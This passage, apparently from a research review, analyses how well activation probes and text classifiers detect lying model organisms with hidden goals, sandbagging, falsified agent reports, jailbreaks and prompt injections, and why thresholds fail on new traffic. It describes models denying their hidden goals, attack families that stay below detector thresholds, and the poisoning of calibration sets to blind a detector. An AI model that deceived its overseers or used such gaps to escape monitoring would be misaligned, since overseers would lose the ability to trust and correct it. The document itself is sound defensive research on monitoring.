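Contextual falsehoods are much easier to label in bulk, so Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on those and tested whether they also detect introspective ones. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. About three quarters start from a conversation in which the assistant has answered honestly or deceptively. A question such as "Did you answer accurately?" follows, and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is true only after an honest answer, and "No" only after a deceptive one. Neither the earlier answer nor the reply predicts the label by itself, so a probe has to respond to the combination. The researchers also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for length and number of messages.

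An estimated 0.74% of the FIBS labels are wrong, judging by Claude Fable 5's verdicts. If errors were random and equally common in both classes, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 0.993 against these labels. Yet the paper's best probe reached 0.998 on held-out transcripts. Either Claude disputed some correct labels or the probe learned to reproduce systematic labelling errors. Other weaknesses are that only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning and that nearly all the text comes from models other than the ones being probed.

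All four probe designs read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The simplest averages six linear probes, and the second replaces each of these with a small neural network. Both read a single token. The third, called EFC, reads every token of the last question and reply, and uses both the average activations and how they vary together. The fourth is the small transformer mentioned earlier, called the axial probe. On held-out FIBS data, the transformer and EFC had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.997, while the single-layer linear probes averaged 0.925. But on the hidden-goal tests below, all four designs had median AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.91, so the extra complexity helped much more on data like the training set than on these tests.

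### The contrast score

The contrast score is a probe's score for the reply "Yes." minus its score for "No." when each answers an added question such as "Did you respond truthfully?"

If the model lied earlier, "Yes." is another falsehood and "No." is a truthful admission. If the model was honest, "No." is the falsehood. Suppose a false reply adds 2 to the probe's score, the word "Yes." adds 0.3 whether or not it is true, and a long conversation adds 3 to the score of either reply.

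| Conversation | Score with "Yes." | Score with "No." | Contrast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, honest | 0.3 | 2.0 | −1.7 |
| Short, lie | 2.3 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Long, honest | 3.3 | 5.0 | −1.7 |
| Long, lie | 5.3 | 3.0 | +2.3 |

With "Yes." alone, the long honest conversation scores higher than the short lie, so any threshold low enough to flag the lie also flags the honest conversation. After the subtraction, a threshold of 0 classifies all four correctly.

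The gain in d' is easy to calculate. Let k be the effect of a false reply, σ the random noise in each score and τ the spread of the offsets between conversations. Then

d' with "Yes." alone = k / √(σ² + τ²)

d' of the contrast score = 2k / (√2 · σ) = √2 · k / σ

With k = 2, σ = 1 and τ = 2, d' rises from 0.9 to 2.8. If all conversations had the same offset, d' would still rise from 2.0 to 2.8, because it would be based on two independent measurements instead of one.

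The offset cancels completely only if it adds the same amount to both scores. The linear version in FIBS converts each score to a probability before subtracting, and probabilities flatten out near 1. In the example, the short lie would have a contrast of 0.41 and the long lie only 0.04. Both are positive, but a threshold of 0.1 would miss the long one. Subtraction also can't remove anything that affects "Yes." and "No." differently, such as a conversation that makes one of the replies sound odd.

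### Identical denials, one of them a lie

The hardest test uses eight model organisms built on Qwen3.6-27B, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one new one. A questioner asks each organism whether it has a particular hidden goal. An organism is lying if it denies having its own goal, but honest if it denies having another organism's goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the organisms' reasoning from the text before scoring.

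In the comparison mentioned earlier, two organisms deny having the same goal, but only one of them has it. The axial probe separated their denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and at its threshold it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. These rates give a d' of 3.4 and a c of +0.2.

However, all the lies in this comparison come from one organism and all the honest denials from the other, so a probe could separate them by some trace of the fine-tuning. The main test avoids this by comparing denials from the same organism, but its lies and honest denials concern different goals. The two tests are more convincing together because their weaknesses differ. A crossed version would ask both organisms about both goals. A probe that tracks lying should then give high scores only when an organism denies its own goal.

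The table gives results for the main test. The last column is the share of lies the probe would catch at the AUROC shown if its scores for each class were normally distributed with equal variance.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies caught at 2% false alarms | Expected from the AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes one cloud provider | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% | 97% |
| Deflects requests that would harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 53% |
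| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 45% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 45% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 42% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 24% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 20% |
| Fails maths questions in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 5% |

For six organisms, the equal-width calculation comes within eight percentage points of the actual hit rate. It fails badly for the other two.

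The hit rates may also be too high. The researchers set each threshold on the same honest answers that they used to measure false alarms. The self-promoting organism has only 209 of these, so about four high-scoring answers determine its threshold. The researchers also kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the goal and honest denials whose reasoning didn't, which left out the unclear cases.

*Self-report* is a baseline that needs no probe. It compares how likely the model is to answer "No" or "Yes" when asked whether it responded truthfully. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the axial probe, and it caught a median of 39% of lies, against 40% for the probe. On individual organisms, the gaps were large in both directions. The probe caught 42% of the lies about flattering Anthropic researchers and self-report caught 7%, but self-report did better on both gender organisms.

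### Two misses, or two wrong labels

The organism with an AUROC of 63% answers maths questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not believe it has this goal when it denies having it. In support, they cite a second method, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, which also did worst on this organism, although its AUROC was 80%. When they added an example of the hidden behaviour earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 93%.

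There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. The test includes only lies whose reasoning mentioned the hidden goal, and some of that reasoning stated outright that the model was trained to underperform. Cooney and colleagues found that their versions of this organism reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. The added example also puts misbehaviour into the text of the lies but not the honest denials, so the probe may be responding to the example. And if we treat a low score as evidence that the model lacks the belief, we can never count a missed lie against the probe.

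The new organism gives a clearer case. When the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, it steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs. It did this on 158 of 159 questions with the enterprise prompt and on none with a free-tier prompt. It denies having this goal to both kinds of user. The probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials but only 2% of the free-tier ones.

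The 2% is a very low hit rate if the free-tier denials are lies, but a good false-alarm rate if they are honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues lean towards thinking they are honest, because training kept the free-tier behaviour close to the original model's. However, the AUROC for the free-tier denials was 0.745, so denials about Bird Labs tended to score higher than other denials. The researchers warn that probing a model before release may miss a goal that only becomes active under other conditions.

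### Why an earlier study found weaker detection

Cooney and colleagues had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion with the same kinds of organism. They tested two activation probes: the Apollo probe, trained on simple facts that a model states under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and their own Did-You-Lie probe, trained on a model's replies to the question "did you lie?". Both did well when the model was prompted to lie, but on trained organisms the median balanced accuracy was 0.52 for Apollo and 0.65 for Did-You-Lie.

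Part of the difference between these two results comes from the threshold. Both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the organisms, which corresponds to a d' of about 1. With curves of equal width, the best balanced accuracy would be 0.68. A strict threshold that flags 1% of honest answers would give 0.54, close to the Apollo probe's 0.52. An AUROC of 0.75 is weak, so a better threshold would have helped only a little.

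On the seven shared organisms, Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.94 for their axial probe and 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The organism's answers about which country a city is in | FIBS |
| Activations | One layer, one token | Six layers, every token of the last question and reply |
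| Text scored | The model's answer to "did you lie?" | The denial itself |
| Honest answers | Control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age | Denials of other organisms' goals |

When Hollinsworth and colleagues used single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS, their median score was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. At the best layer, probe design accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 gap, and at the worst layer it accounts for the whole gap. They haven't separated the effects of the remaining differences. In this comparison the axial probe also read text that included the organism's reasoning, which mentions the hidden goal, so its score of 0.94 isn't evidence that it can detect lies from the denial alone. On the organism that fails maths questions, the older probe did slightly better, at about 0.74 against 0.70.

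### Different lies need different probes

Most probes do far worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on new kinds, so d' falls from 3.3 to 0.6. Adding more examples of the same kind made transfer slightly worse on average. In the training data, a system prompt tells the model to lie, and a probe can partly learn to detect that instruction. Training on more of this data then makes the probe rely more on the instruction, a nuisance feature that other lies don't have.

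The activations usually still contain the information needed to separate lies from honest answers. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe trained on other data had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, while a probe trained on the sandbagging data reached 0.869. The second figure is an optimistic estimate of how well the activations separate the two, because that probe could also have learned quirks of the dataset.

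One response is to build a probe for each kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, 2026) trained probes on simple facts that a model states under a pair of system prompts, one honest and one dishonest. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They then wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

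| Probe | Mean AUROC | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 0.689 | 0.7 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate data | 0.721 | 0.8 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 1.2 |

The last row overstates the benefit, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each dataset's winning probe using the results on that same dataset. The differences between probes are still partly real, since when they chose a winner on half of a dataset, it came first on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance.

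An operator would have to choose a probe before seeing any labelled lies. To test how well such a choice works, Natarajan and colleagues generated 16 new datasets, each with a known kind of deception. The probe matched to that kind beat the standard probe on 12 datasets but ranked among the top three on only 8. The prompts used to generate the datasets asked for those specific kinds of deception, and real lies may not fit them as closely.

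The alternative is one probe with broader training data, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on a single kind of lie often failed on other kinds, while training on all of them together worked well on every dataset. That result doesn't show whether the probe would detect a kind of lie left out of training. Moustafa and colleagues found that a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best training set for the lies in Liars' Bench. Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more data, and their probes got steadily better at detecting sabotage by agents as they added transcripts. Including more kinds of transcript helped little when the total number was fixed.

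### Rankings below chance

Some probes do worse than guessing on new lies. In another Liars' Bench dataset, Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, models say whether they know the answer to a hazardous question, and most lies are false claims not to know it. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.95 on lies the model was prompted to tell, but 0.12 on this dataset.

Neither a badly placed threshold nor an offset that raises every score equally can cause this, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which neither one changes. An AUROC of 0.12 means that a random honest answer outscores a random lie 88% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of −1.7. If the two score curves have equal widths, a threshold that catches half of the lies would also flag 95% of the honest answers. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC from 0.12 to 0.88 on these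 lies, but lower it from 0.95 to 0.05 on the others.

By contrast, a probe trained in the same way at layer 40 instead of layer 20 had a true threshold problem (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026, *The Geometry of Lies*). Its AUROC on the same dataset was 0.936, but it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. The lies mostly scored above the honest answers, so lowering the threshold would catch many of them.

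The ranking reverses only if honest answers score higher than lies on average. In the earlier model of nuisance features, the gap between the classes is a + b(2ρ − 1). Suppose the effect of lying, a, is 1 and the effect of the nuisance feature, b, is 2.7. If the feature accompanies every lie in training, the gap is 3.7 and the AUROC is 0.996. If it accompanies only honest answers in the new data, the gap is −1.7 and the AUROC is 0.11, even though the effect of lying is still 1.

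The wording of the answers is a likely nuisance feature. Al Zami and colleagues counted denials of knowledge in 125 of the 139 lies but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A detector that only flagged denials would have an AUROC of 0.916, and one that scored denials below all other answers would have an AUROC of 0.084. A probe trained on confident false statements might well give "I do not know" a low score.

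Moustafa and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19 on the Mistral version of this dataset with five types of probe. They infer that the model represents a denial made under safety pressure in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. The wording could be a simpler explanation. Probes trained on the dataset itself reached AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.95, but this is less impressive because they could have learned to recognise denials by their wording.

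In other datasets, the model's role may explain the probe's errors. On one part of the honesty benchmark MASK, Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, and their best targeted probe had 0.697. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asked whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this probe may respond to the model departing from its role, which called for protecting the company, while a probe for overt lies responds more to whether the statement is correct.

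To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared only answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama's set contained 78 lies and 112 honest denials. On these answers, the layer-40 probe's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.779, and its d' from 2.2 to 1.1. They also built a *knowledge direction* without using any lies. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same denials after both sets, and subtracted one set's average activations from the other's. This direction had an AUROC of 0.793 on the identical answers.

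Random directions are a useful comparison because the best 2.5% of them reached an AUROC of at least 0.733, whereas chance alone would produce about 0.58 with this number of answers. The lies and honest denials must therefore differ along many directions, probably because they respond to different questions. The knowledge direction beat the random directions clearly on Llama and Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, which had only 34 lies. Even with identical wording, a probe could respond partly to the question's subject. A stricter test would be to ask two versions of a model the same question when only one of them can answer it correctly.

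## Checking whether a threshold holds on other traffic

Developers usually set a probe's threshold on one collection of harmless text and then run the probe on another. If it starts to miss cases or flag too much, the threshold may be in the wrong place, which is easy to fix. Or the scores may no longer separate the classes, in which case developers need to improve the probe itself. The deception probe that flagged none of 139 lies still ranked most of them above the honest answers, so it needed little more than a lower threshold. To find out which problem a probe has, an evaluator can test it twice on the new traffic, once with the old threshold and once with a new one.

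### The frozen and the refitted threshold

The test has four steps:

1. Set the threshold so that it flags a chosen share of one set of non-cases, such as 5%, and record the hit rate on known cases.
2. Keep that threshold and measure the false-alarm rate and the hit rate on the new traffic.
3. Set a new threshold that flags the same share of the new traffic's own non-cases.
4. Measure the hit rate again and compare it with the one from step 1.

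If the hit rate returns to its original level, the criterion caused the failure. If no threshold restores the hit rate at that false-alarm rate, the probe has lost sensitivity.

Suppose the original scores centre on 0 for non-cases and 3 for cases, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In one new kind of traffic, every score is 1.5 higher. In another, only the non-cases score 1.5 higher, perhaps because they are harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

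| | Original | Shifted | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of non-cases | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Centre of cases | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| d' | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| False alarms, old threshold | 5% | 44% | 44% |
| Hits, old threshold | 91% | 99.8% | 91% |
| False alarms, new threshold | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Hits, new threshold | 91% | 91% | 44% |

The old threshold flags 44% of non-cases in both kinds of new traffic, so you can tell from the false-alarm rate that the threshold no longer holds, but not why. The hit rate under the old threshold is also an unreliable guide, because it stays at 91% on the overlapping traffic even though the probe's d' has halved there. The hit rate can also fall when d' is unchanged. If every score were 1.5 lower than in the original traffic, the old threshold would catch 44% of cases and flag 0.1% of non-cases, and a new threshold would restore the 91% hit rate.

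The new threshold should be tested on different non-cases from the ones used to set it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares prompt-injection detectors at 1% thresholds chosen on the same harmless data used to evaluate them. This favours the detectors, because a real system has to choose its threshold in advance.

### Curated prompts and real users

The closest test on model internals concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on four chat models and twelve families of jailbreak. One detector is a linear probe, and another, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 stored prompts. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied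 it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, which real users had sent to chatbots.

On ToxicChat, MTK flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless prompts, depending on the model, and the linear probe flagged 12% to 20%. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could push the rate up to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat led to fewer false alarms, so the small calibration set doesn't explain the high rates.

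Tehabsim and colleagues then set new thresholds on other ToxicChat prompts. The table shows the linear probe's results under both thresholds. Hit rates are averages over the twelve families, so the d' and c values are approximate.

| Model | False alarms and hits, Dolly threshold | False alarms and hits, ToxicChat threshold | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 20%, 95% | 4%, 71% | 2.5 → 2.3 | −0.4 → +0.6 |
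| Llama-3 | 12%, 88% | 3%, 68% | 2.3 → 2.4 | 0.0 → +0.7 |
| Mistral | 17%, 77% | 3%, 51% | 1.7 → 1.9 | +0.1 → +0.9 |
| Vicuna | 16%, 77% | 5%, 40% | 1.7 → 1.4 | +0.1 → +0.9 |

Recalibrating the threshold corrected the false-alarm rate but lowered the hit rate by 20 to 36 percentage points. Response bias (c) changed a great deal, and sensitivity (d') changed only a little.

These results resemble the overlapping case in the invented example more than the shifted case. Only the harmless prompts changed. On Llama-2, the probe caught 95% of attacks with a threshold meant to flag 5% of Dolly prompts, but 71% with one that flagged 4% of ToxicChat prompts. The probe had lower sensitivity on ToxicChat, and the Dolly threshold was also a poor fit there. One likely reason is that the probe's training data included other Dolly prompts as harmless examples, so it gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores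 and looked better on them than it would on real traffic.

### Attacks that stay below the threshold

The recalibrated detectors hardly catch some attack families, which the averages don't show. SAA adds an optimised suffix to a harmful request, AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates, and the Zulu family translates requests into Zulu. The last column gives the hit rate expected from the AUROC if the two curves had equal width.

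| Detector and model | Attack | AUROC | Hits | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama-2 | SAA | 0.942 | 11% | 73% |
| MTK, Llama-2 | Zulu | 0.902 | 3% | 59% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% | 55% |
| MTK, Mistral | AutoDAN | 0.925 | 11% | 64% |
| Linear probe, Llama-2 | SAA | 0.882 | 0.2% | 47% |
| Linear probe, Llama-3 | SAA | 0.586 | 0% | 6% |

In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a hit rate below 20%. At a stricter target of 1% false alarms, the highest average hit rate among the four detectors was 42%, for the linear probe on Llama-3.

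The scores of one attack family can cluster in a narrow band, like those of the falsified reports in *AgentDecept*. For SAA on Llama-2, the band lies just under MTK's threshold. The detector catches 11% of these attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. On 500 harmless prompts, the difference is eleven false alarms (38 instead of 27). Lowering the threshold solves the problem for an operator who can tolerate the higher rate, but not for one who has to stay at 5%.

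Tehabsim and colleagues call this an operating-point failure, as distinct from a ranking failure such as the linear probe's AUROC of 0.586 on Llama-3. They also checked whether the result depended on the requests, because the original SAA prompts all ask for the same thing. When they attached the suffixes to 850 different requests, MTK caught 11% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffixes it caught 94% and 97%, so the suffixes themselves make the detector miss requests it would otherwise catch.

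### Calibration data and reference data

A detector depends on two collections of examples. *Reference data* determine how it computes scores. For a linear probe they are the training set, and for MTK they are the 1,600 stored prompts. *Calibration data* are the non-cases on which someone sets the threshold. If R is the reference data, C the calibration data and s(x; R) the score of an input x, the detector flags x when

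s(x; R) > τ

where τ is the 95th percentile of the scores of the prompts in C, for a 5% target.

With R fixed, changing C affects only the threshold τ. This moves the operating point along the same ROC curve and leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the inputs keep their order. Changing R changes the scores and can reorder the inputs, which gives a new ROC curve. It also changes the scores of the prompts in C, so τ has to be set again.

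Tehabsim and colleagues tested the effect of R by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 stored harmful prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks. They set a new 5% threshold each time.

| Model | SAA attacks caught | Average for the other eleven families |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4% → 71% | 61% → 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 79% → 73% |
| Vicuna | 1% → 100% | 56% → 49% |
| Mistral | 44% → 32% | 47% → 10% |

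With ordinary harmful prompts in place of the new ones, the hit rate for SAA stayed at 1% or less on Llama-3 and Vicuna, so the content of the new prompts caused the improvement on those two models. The new prompts also lowered the hit rate for other attacks, and on Mistral they made every result worse.

These are hit rates, so a change in either the ranking or the threshold could explain them. There is direct evidence that reference data affect the ranking. Three prompts in the pool of harmful examples were formatting errors. Across 50 random draws of the stored prompts, MTK's AUROC for SAA on Llama-2 rose with the number of these errors in the draw (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUROC.

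A result from one draw of reference data can be misleading. On Mistral, redrawing only the stored prompts made SAA's hit rate vary from 0% to 100%. Among about 50 choices of random seeds, those in MTK's public release gave the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth.

### When a new threshold does not help

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) applied the same test to four detectors that read text instead of activations. Three are released classifiers, and the fourth is a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, asked whether an input contains an injection. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts, then kept that threshold for other kinds of attack. The table shows results for 150 instructions, hidden in documents, to change the form of the model's output, for instance by answering in a cipher, with 778 harmless documents as the non-cases.

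| Detector | AUROC | False alarms and hits, old threshold | Hits, new 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.424 | 40%, 31% | 1% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 0.625 | 15%, 31% | 4% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 0.585 | 3%, 3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.909 | 0.1%, 20% | not reported |

The three classifiers fail to distinguish attacks from harmless documents. ProtectAI-v2 flags harmless documents more often than attacks, and at a 1% false-alarm rate it detects almost no attacks. The two larger classifiers had 31% hit rates because their thresholds were far too loose for these documents.

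Qwen's threshold is clearly wrong, but the model has probably lost some sensitivity as well. Biswas attributes the misses entirely to the threshold, because Qwen's AUROC is high and it flagged only about one harmless document in 777. But an AUROC of 0.909 is compatible with many misses at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the score distributions for attacks and harmless documents are equally wide, a new threshold would raise the hit rate from 20% to about 33%, or to about 45% if we calculate d' from the old operating point rather than the AUROC. Qwen caught 69% of ordinary, direct attacks at the same false-alarm rate, and matching that here would take a false-alarm rate of about 8%. In the same study, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a similar AUROC of 0.894 on injections with harmful content and caught 32% of them at its new threshold, which supports the lower estimate.

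A probe or classifier can also lose its sensitivity while its false-alarm rate changes little. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained classifiers on the tool calls in one benchmark, AgentDrift, and tested them on another, AgentDojo. On AgentDrift, one classifier caught 77% of hijacked runs and flagged 19% of the others. On AgentDojo, it flagged 22% of hijacked runs and 22% of the others. An operator who checked only the false-alarm rate would have thought the threshold had held fairly well. All the classifiers they transferred this way had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, so no threshold could have helped. The same kind of classifier reached an AUROC of 0.80 after training on AgentDojo, which suggests that such cases call for better training data.

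### Safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones

A probe's false-positive rate can depend more on the choice of harmless text than on a change of model. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved linear probes between language models by rotating one model's activations to align with another's, using 600 unlabelled sentences. They set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset, then applied it to XSTest, which contains safe prompts that sound unsafe. The transferred probes flagged 31% of these safe prompts. Probes built directly on the target model flagged 27%, so most of the rise from 5% came from the change of prompts rather than the transfer.

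Alpman and Altun then set new thresholds on half of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and measured false alarms on the other half. The false alarm rate was about 5%, but any score, even a random number, would give that result if both halves come from the same source. They therefore compared the probes by the share of unsafe prompts each one caught at that rate.

| Probe | Unsafe prompts caught at 5% false alarms | d' |
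|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference, built on the target model | 86% | 2.7 |
| Mean-difference, transferred | 81% | 2.5 |
| Logistic regression, transferred | 51% | 1.7 |
| Logistic regression, transferred by an older method | 6% | 0.1 |

The mean-difference probes' false alarms came largely from a badly placed threshold, and recalibrating it makes these probes useful detectors. Recalibration also gives the probe in the last row a false-alarm rate of 5%, even though that probe can hardly tell safe prompts from unsafe ones.

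### How cheap recalibration is

A common reply is that new traffic makes the threshold unreliable but leaves the signal intact, so an operator only has to recalibrate now and then. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for a detector of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. The detector's score is the rate at which a large model accepts words proposed by a smaller one, not the output of a probe. On clean prompts this rate averaged about 0.68 for summarisation and 0.83 for maths problems, so a single threshold would treat the two tasks very differently. The AUROC stayed at 0.965 or above for chat, maths and code, but fell to 0.874 for summarisation. The paper recommends setting thresholds on recent traffic and updating them as the workload changes.

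The best evidence that a threshold can fail while the AUROC barely changes comes from model updates. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, replaced the model under a linear probe for harmful prompts but kept the probe and its threshold, set for a 1% false-alarm rate, fixed. In 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, but the AUROC never moved by more than 0.006. The largest increase in false alarms was from 1.0% to 15.1%. In the comparison where false alarms fell by more than half, the hit rate dropped from 74% to 37%, while the AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

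Shire and Kim then ran the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and used the scores to set a new threshold. In all nine comparisons where they tried this, the false-alarm rate returned almost exactly to 1%. In the worst case, the hit rate was 35%, compared with 40% before the update, so nearly all of the failure came from the old threshold. This repair needs no new labels, because the developer already knew that the stored prompts were harmless, and updating the model doesn't change that.

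When the cause of a shift is known in advance, the threshold can be set to account for it. The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) flags a document if any window of its text scores above the threshold. With a 1% false-alarm rate per window and 402 independent windows in a 2,000-word document, it would flag 98% of harmless documents of that length, even though its AUROC on such documents is 0.998. To flag only 1% of them, the threshold would have to be high enough that only 0.0025% of harmless windows score above it. The contrast score for deception probes deals with another known cause, offsets between conversations.

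Recalibration is harder when the traffic itself has changed and nobody has labelled it. An operator might assume that nearly all of it is harmless and set the threshold to flag 1% of everything. If a share π of the traffic consists of cases, and the threshold flags a share q of all inputs, then

q = π · H + (1 − π) · FA

so the hit rate H can't exceed q / π. For a probe with a d' of 3, a 1% threshold set on pure non-cases catches 75% of cases. If 1% of the calibration traffic consists of unrecognised cases, the hit rate falls to 63%, and if 5% does, it falls to 20%. The probe ranks inputs as well as before, but the cases themselves have pushed the threshold up.

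Shire and Kim measured this effect by setting the threshold at its old rank in new, unlabelled traffic. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, the hit rate fell to between 21% and 23% on one dataset and to about 32% on the other. An attacker who can add prompts to the calibration set can lower the hit rate further. A 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts sits near the tenth-highest score, so ten high-scoring harmful prompts are enough to determine it. When the set included the ten highest-scoring harmful prompts, the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

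Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled runs from a new domain to set thresholds that would reproduce the old alert rate. For one detector, false alarms fell from between 50% and 72% to between 22% and 31%, which is still high. A second detector would catch only 12% to 27% of hijacked runs if 2% of the runs were hijacked.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) proposes removing likely cases from a contaminated calibration set. A reviewer could also label inputs from the highest score downwards, because lower-scoring inputs don't affect where the threshold goes. With 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are cases, and the probe with a d' of 3, the reviewer can stop after reading about 175 inputs, because these will include 99 non-cases, or 1% of all the non-cases.

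To check a threshold on new traffic, an operator needs a set of inputs that they know are non-cases. Building this set takes little work if a reviewer can recognise a case by reading it. That is feasible for prompt injection, where the planted instruction is in the text. For deception and evaluation awareness, the text alone often doesn't settle the label, so an operator may collect plenty of new traffic and still not know which inputs are non-cases.

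## Working out what a flag is worth when cases are rare

Even if a threshold holds on new traffic, most of the inputs it flags may be non-cases. A probe's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of cases in the traffic. Test sets usually contain a far higher share of cases than real traffic does, so precision can be much higher on a test set than in real use.

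### Precision and posterior odds

Out of N inputs with a base rate of π, a probe flags πHN cases and (1 − π) · FA · N non-cases. Dividing the flagged cases by all flagged inputs gives Bayes' rule for precision:

precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π) · FA)

The same rule is simpler in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × H / FA

The prior odds, π / (1 − π), are the number of cases per non-case in the traffic, and the posterior odds are the same ratio among the flagged inputs. The probe affects the posterior odds only through H / FA, its *likelihood ratio*. A probe that catches 94% of cases and flags 2% of non-cases has a likelihood ratio of 47. The table shows what this probe would flag in 100,000 inputs.

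| Base rate | Prior odds | Cases flagged | Non-cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 9,400 | 1,800 | 84% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 940 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 94 | 1,998 | 4.5% |

This is a very good probe, with a d' of 3.6. At a base rate of 0.1%, its flags are still informative, because a flagged input is 45 times as likely to be a case as an average input, but 21 of every 22 flags are wrong. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.094%, and supporting that claim would require testing the probe on more than 3,000 non-cases.

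The base rate can differ greatly between models doing the same tasks. In *AgentDecept*, the judge found falsification in 90 of 459 runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 7 of 405 by GPT-6 Astra and none of 472 by Claude Opus 5. If the falsification probe worked equally well on all three, with the 56.8% hit rate and 2% false-alarm rate from its middle threshold, its precision would be 87% on Gemini, 33% on GPT-6 Astra and 0% on Claude. These tasks put agents under pressure to mislead, so falsification is probably rarer in ordinary use.

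### The best threshold for given costs

The right threshold depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of error is. Let C_miss be the harm from a miss and C_FA the harm from a false alarm, and suppose correct decisions do no harm. Flagging an input with score x is worthwhile if the probability that it is a case, times C_miss, exceeds the probability that it is not, times C_FA. This means the odds that it is a case must exceed C_FA / C_miss.

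Those odds are the prior odds times L(x), the height of the case curve at x divided by the height of the non-case curve. The best rule is therefore to flag x when L(x) exceeds

β = ((1 − π) / π) × (C_FA / C_miss)

If both curves are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and d', then L(x) = exp(d'x − d'²/2). The threshold stands at d'/2 + c, and substituting that for x gives

ln β = d' · c

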